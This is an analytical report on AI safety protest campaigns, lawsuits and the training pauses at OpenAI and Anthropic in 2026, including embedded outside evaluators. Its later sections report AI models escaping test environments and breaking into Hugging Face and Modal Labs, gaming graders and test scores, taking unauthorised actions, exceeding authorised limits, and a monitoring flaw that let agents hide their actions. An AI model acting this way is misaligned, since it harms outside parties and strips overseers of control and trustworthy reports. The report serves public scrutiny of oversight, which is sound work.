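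A private group can sue under this law only if the practice has cost it money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harms that the companies' models could cause. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted that a similar diversion of staff time could be enough, in a doctors' association's suit against an insurer. The nonprofits will still have to show that they diverted those resources because of the five companies and not as part of their ordinary campaigning.

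Accounts of what the plaintiffs want differ slightly. ABC News reports that they asked the judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Their press release, as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, focuses on the most advanced and dangerous systems. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* says the freeze would last until guardrails are in place. A judge who granted the freeze would have to decide which models were too advanced and which guardrails were good enough.

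A court order would have a great advantage over the conditional pledge because it could stop five competitors on the same day, without any of them having to trust the others. But it would not bind Chinese laboratories, and the companies would certainly argue that they were falling behind them. Judges are also reluctant to settle complicated policy questions that legislators could decide, and much of the harm that most worries the nonprofits has not happened, so the nonprofits will probably not get the full freeze.

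Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed four days later, relies on the same two areas of law but looks stronger. It concerns an attack that has already happened, Bonta is asking the court to change how one company works rather than to stop an industry, and an attorney general does not have to prove a financial loss. The nonprofits' case could still be useful without a freeze if it survives long enough for their lawyers to demand internal documents. Musk's lawsuit failed, but it still revealed the delays that OpenAI's safety committee had requested.

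For now, the lawsuit changes nothing for people who use the companies' chatbots, according to Tom's Guide. The companies did not immediately comment, and there is no known ruling from the weeks after the filing.

### Whether radicals help moderates

Sociologists call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. The radical flank effect is the change this flank causes in support for the movement's moderates. It can be positive, if radicals make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if they make the whole movement look unreasonable.

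Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested whether radical groups increase support for moderate ones in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and another group in the same movement, whose tactics and aims varied. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it had radical aims. Radical tactics made the moderates seem less extreme, and participants identified with them more.

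The radicals themselves usually lose support. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found across six experiments that people were less supportive of movements whose protests were more extreme. In one experiment, some participants read that an invented animal rights group had marched peacefully, and others that it had broken into an animal-testing facility.

Social Change Lab, a British research group, looked for the effect outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. This fits a radical flank effect, but the increase was small and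 a survey can't rule out other causes as an experiment can. Social Change Lab also credits Insulate Britain, another group that blocked roads, with making home insulation a much bigger public issue, though Insulate Britain said its direct action had failed.

These results may not apply to AI. Stop AI differs from PauseAI in its tactics and in its aim, which is a permanent ban. If Simpson and colleagues are right, only the tactics could help PauseAI, but sitting in front of a door is mild compared with destroying property. A hunger strike mainly endangers the person fasting, so people may react to it differently.

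The public also has to have heard of the radicals. Just Stop Oil was a household name in Britain by late 2022, but Stop AI is not one in the United States. The experiments and the survey measured what the public thought of campaign groups. They did not test the effect that matters most here, which is whether a company makes a concession to a moderate group because a radical one is protesting outside.

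Radical activism could also hurt the wider movement. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist whom reports linked to Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that violence can bring down a whole movement by tarnishing it. The writer Anton Leicht fears that popular protest will link serious AI safety organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". No study has yet measured whether radical AI groups help or hurt moderate ones, so campaigners cannot count on Stop AI to make PauseAI look moderate.

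### Staff, voters and legislators

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that protest can change what is politically possible. It holds that any policy acceptable in current politics would be far too weak, and that campaigners should make a pause a serious option even if governments choose something else. On this view, a march that gets nothing from OpenAI could still succeed. Aleesa Carbo, an AI researcher at the July march, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that demonstrations might not be enough alone but could lead people to contact their representatives.

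Protesters might also influence the companies' staff, whom the September marchers asked to resign. Kokotajlo and Coxon's presence shows that some insiders share the protesters' fears, but Kokotajlo left OpenAI well before the hunger strikes, and Coxon is not known to have resigned because of a protest. On the day of the flotation, David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that warns of AI risks, doubted that the demonstrations would sway Anthropic's employees. Any effect inside the company could still be hard to see, as it was at the German drug companies.

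Public opinion is on the protesters' side, but it is unclear whether the protests are the reason. Before the hunger strikes, a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that 72 percent of people in Britain would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62 percent in 2023. Trazzi says the task is less to convince people than to tell them they have a voice.

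Recruiting those people may make the demand less clear. Rogers thinks the climate movement could include many kinds of group because they agreed on an overall goal, and AI campaigners have no equivalent. Some signs at the October protest were about data centres' water use. In New York on flotation day, protesters linked a freeze on AI to ending war and abolishing the US immigration agency. Adding causes could bring in more people, but it would also give legislators who oppose those causes an easy reason to ignore the one about AI. PauseAI's American branch worries about this and wants support from both parties.

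The best evidence of influence on legislators comes from Britain, where 60 parliamentarians signed PauseAI's letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the United States, Democrats won control of Congress two weeks after the October walkouts, and ABC News reports that they were stressing the need to regulate AI. The summer's hacking incidents are a more likely reason for that emphasis than a protest by two dozen people outside OpenAI. Opponents of regulation are also far better funded than the protesters. A network of political committees supporting pro-AI candidates started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

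Rules won through quiet lobbying, however, are easier to repeal than rules with a large public following. Advocates working inside government helped shape President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which changed public opinion quickly although slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. But Parliament took twenty years to ban the trade after the main abolitionist committee formed in 1787, and slavery itself ended about three decades after the ban. Protesters who expect AI to escape human control within a few years believe they have much less time.

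## The training pauses and the shelved release of 2026

By the summer of 2026, protesters had been asking AI companies for well over a year to stop training more powerful models. That summer, OpenAI paused some of its training twice, for two weeks and then for eleven days, and Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Companies give up much more by taking these steps than by adopting a policy or forming a committee. But the steps followed a series of serious security failures, so it is hard to tell what part, if any, campaigners played in them.

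### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company used only internally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the models also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and were trying to raise their test scores.

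OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. It says that immediately after the incident it stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training pushes the model towards whatever scored well.) OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the company wanted time to strengthen its isolated test environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

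Smaller training runs and tests continued, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that other research and work on customer products did too. The pause delayed OpenAI's next products but did not affect the ones it was already selling. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify them. It said the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored.

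OpenAI had reason to stop sooner. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had appeared in the company's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several later warnings that staff missed or did not act on. Staff let the tests continue in June, and OpenAI paused only after its agents had broken into another company.

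### Delaying Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. It slowed Astra's development and told the White House it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

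OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and said the company's new safeguards were good enough for a release. In a test modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran that test itself. It released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the delay, and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

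OpenAI had never published a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't work out how many weeks of sales it gave up.

### The letter that executives signed

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of several AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later.

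The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by SmarterX. Such tools might include ways for one country to check that another had stopped a training run. The letter did not ask any company to stop anything. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the request to the government as preparation for a slowdown that might never be necessary.

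Many of the people who run AI companies signed this letter themselves, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. So it wasn't really a case of employees pressuring their managers, as Google's staff had done when they petitioned Sundar Pichai to change his mind over Maven. But it did give worried employees a respectable way to voice their concerns in public.

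OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" and offered to contribute to government-led work, which committed the company to very little. By the end of August, Anthropic had gone further and wanted a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down "as soon as possible". Neither endorsement requires a company to act first, a weakness they share with the conditional pledge that marchers had demanded.

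### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

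Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company paused outside organisations' cyber tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also paused reinforcement learning in the practice environments it considered riskiest. Most of that training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still awaited human review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that lower-risk training continued and that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments.

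The *Axios* article also mentions that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Anthropic's own post dates these changes to April, before the July incidents, when the company decided that attackers would want to steal its Mythos models and that its defences were not keeping up.

Anthropic had also interrupted its training earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of work on one model after noticing that the model had learned to game its graders, for example by adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze all changes to its practice environments for about a month because staff were adding new ones faster than anyone could check them. During the freeze it flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the environments.

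No campaign is known to have asked for any of this, and Anthropic described it months later in a post partly meant to reassure people. If the account is accurate, a developer will sometimes accept delays because of what its own staff find. The work still failed to prevent the incidents, and Anthropic admits that it overlooked tests run by outside organisations.

### September's escape, the shelved model and the accord

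On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside every leading developer, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

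OpenAI's second pause began eight days later, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and, according to the Press Trust of India, stopped tests in which those models used tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

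Those results cast doubt on the first pause. OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August because it believed the environment met its new security requirements, and within a month a model had escaped. OpenAI may have made an honest mistake, since the second round of testing found flaws nobody had known about. But in August no outsider had to agree that the repairs were good enough before training resumed.

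Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for staying within such limits.

The next day President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force. The July letter had asked Washington to support tools for slowing developers down, but nothing in the AP's description would do that.

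### What caused the pauses

The security incidents explain the pauses best. Both companies restricted the kind of work involved soon after their incidents, and they resumed it when they thought they had fixed the problem. According to *Axios*, Altman said that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause.

But the danger alone had not been enough in May or June. In July OpenAI also had a victim, bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits. These arrived together, so the timing can't show which mattered most.

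The September pause is more informative. The escape was contained and much smaller than the one in July, but OpenAI stopped training, halting its most valuable research, before the public knew about the incident. In June, staff had let tests continue. They may have learned from the summer, or the company's lawyers may have worried about how a second attack would look because California was already investigating the first.

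Internal test results clearly contributed to Astra's delay and to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, since OpenAI cited them both times. But they may not have been enough without the attack. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex in February despite rating it High. It treated Astra differently partly because Astra's rating was a level higher, and partly because by August people had seen what an escaped model could do.

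The letter probably did not cause OpenAI's first pause. Altman was talking about a pause within two days of the letter's publication, and OpenAI says it imposed its first restrictions immediately after the attack. The letter could have influenced later decisions, including the September one, but Pachocki, as OpenAI's chief scientist, had little need of a petition to bring the issue to his attention. Quieter pressure from staff cannot be ruled out and would leave little public trace.

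There is no sign that customers or business partners forced the companies to act. OpenAI's customers lost nothing they already had, unlike the users who protested the loss of GPT-4o. Anthropic itself put demands on its partners, requiring outside evaluators to adopt stricter security practices before resuming their cyber tests.

California announced its subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September and sued in November, so neither can have started the pauses, but fear of regulation could have. OpenAI told the White House about Astra's delay though it didn't have to, which suggests that it cared what officials thought. A company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers also has reason to consult its lawyers before it receives a subpoena.

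The street protests came shortly before both of OpenAI's pauses, but other events may explain the pauses. Stop the AI Race marched on 11 July, in the same week as the attack, and OpenAI paused some of its work later that month. The group marched again on 17 September, and OpenAI paused again three days later, after an escape that no protester knew about. The pauses also did not match the protesters' demand for a conditional pledge, since OpenAI stopped some training while its rivals carried on, and restarted without asking them for anything.

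### Whether a slowdown suits the leading companies

A sceptic would say that the leading companies have the most to gain from a slowdown, because they keep their lead if everyone stops at once. Amodei published his essay about ten weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when a reputation for responsibility might have helped attract investors.

Willison discusses the employees' letter alongside an argument about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic had not signed a letter in favour of such models. In Anthropic's own statement, Amodei called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a company trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's sales regardless of its other effects. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

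This suspicion is more convincing as an explanation of the companies' statements than of their actions. A leading company risks little by calling for everyone to slow down, but shelving a model gives its competitors time to catch up. *Axios* calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would be better off if all held back but each does better by pressing on. A purely selfish company in that position would not pause alone. The letter's signatories also included staff at small developers such as Thinking Machines, who would have little reason to want the current ranking frozen.

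The reply has limits, though. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the same summer, so neither can have fallen far behind the other. OpenAI was still selling the original Astra when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so it gave up only the extra money the newer model would have earned. A model that ignores its limits could also hurt customers and bring more lawsuits, so holding it back may simply have been good business.

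Going public also gives a company reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents less than four months before it sold shares, and in October it let outsiders publish criticism of its safety practices without its approval. A company that cared only about its share price would probably have waited until December.

### Pauses compared with promises

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February and then paused some training in the summer. These pauses would not have satisfied people who had defended the promise, because they were partial and lasted only until the company fixed particular faults. Still, the pauses suggest that a developer's decision to stop depends less on a written pledge than on whether something has visibly gone wrong.

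In August OpenAI let some Astra training continue under stricter security and stopped the rest, although its framework called for a halt once a model was rated Critical, until the safeguards were adequate. It did not formally declare the model Critical until 1 September, by which time it considered the safeguards adequate. A strict reader could say that OpenAI should have stopped all the training on 7 August, when it first suspected the model was Critical. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the rating and that the work it allowed met the new security standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had meanwhile begun rewriting the framework.

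Outsiders had almost no way to check the pauses. At OpenAI's request, METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis of the July attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confined it to the events of 7 to 13 July. Each organisation also had a researcher working at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, while much of the research was on hold. They were there to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system, not to confirm that training had stopped. On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, people who relied on OpenAI's public statements would apparently have thought the pause was still in force.

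A company that falsely claimed to have paused training would be taking a big risk, because hundreds of employees would know it was lying. That makes the companies' accounts believable in outline, but it doesn't confirm details such as how much training continued under another name.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman had both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this access matters. Outsiders have usually tested finished models shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the July attack developed much earlier, in models that nobody was about to release. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wanted this kind of work for itself, but Anthropic's experience supports its argument.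 Anthropic says its own pre-release checks did not reveal how badly its models would behave.

Anthropic mostly kept its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The other evaluators Anthropic has named have less access, and some need its permission to publish.

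OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with three of OpenAI's.

| Evaluator and company | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | No approval needed; narrow removals |
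| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | One person each, three weeks in July and August | Code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, periods and questions; staff chosen by OpenAI | Its own conclusions, but OpenAI can hold back supporting evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

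Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo simply because it was unflattering. Apollo can also explain how any restriction weakened its conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. This is a real protection because readers will at least know where the gaps are. But Apollo can't publish something important it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

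Under a separate agreement, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can choose what to investigate in it. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models as they work. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover by OpenAI, which counts in favour of its independence.

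OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reads this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act, which is more than OpenAI said. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement left out Altman's pledge of 12 September, which was the stronger promise. California's lawsuit can't have produced the agreements, because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared on 13 November, three days before the state sued.

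The first evaluators' report came out on 22 October. METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page version and the public got only a broad summary. Two visiting researchers had found serious faults in three weeks, which is a good argument for giving more outside researchers access.

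Even Anthropic's arrangement may be too small. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and would struggle to keep up with the paperwork. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of them. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

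None of the agreements is known to give an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a launch. The closest any comes to a release decision is Transluce's plan to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results to decide that a model is ready for the public.
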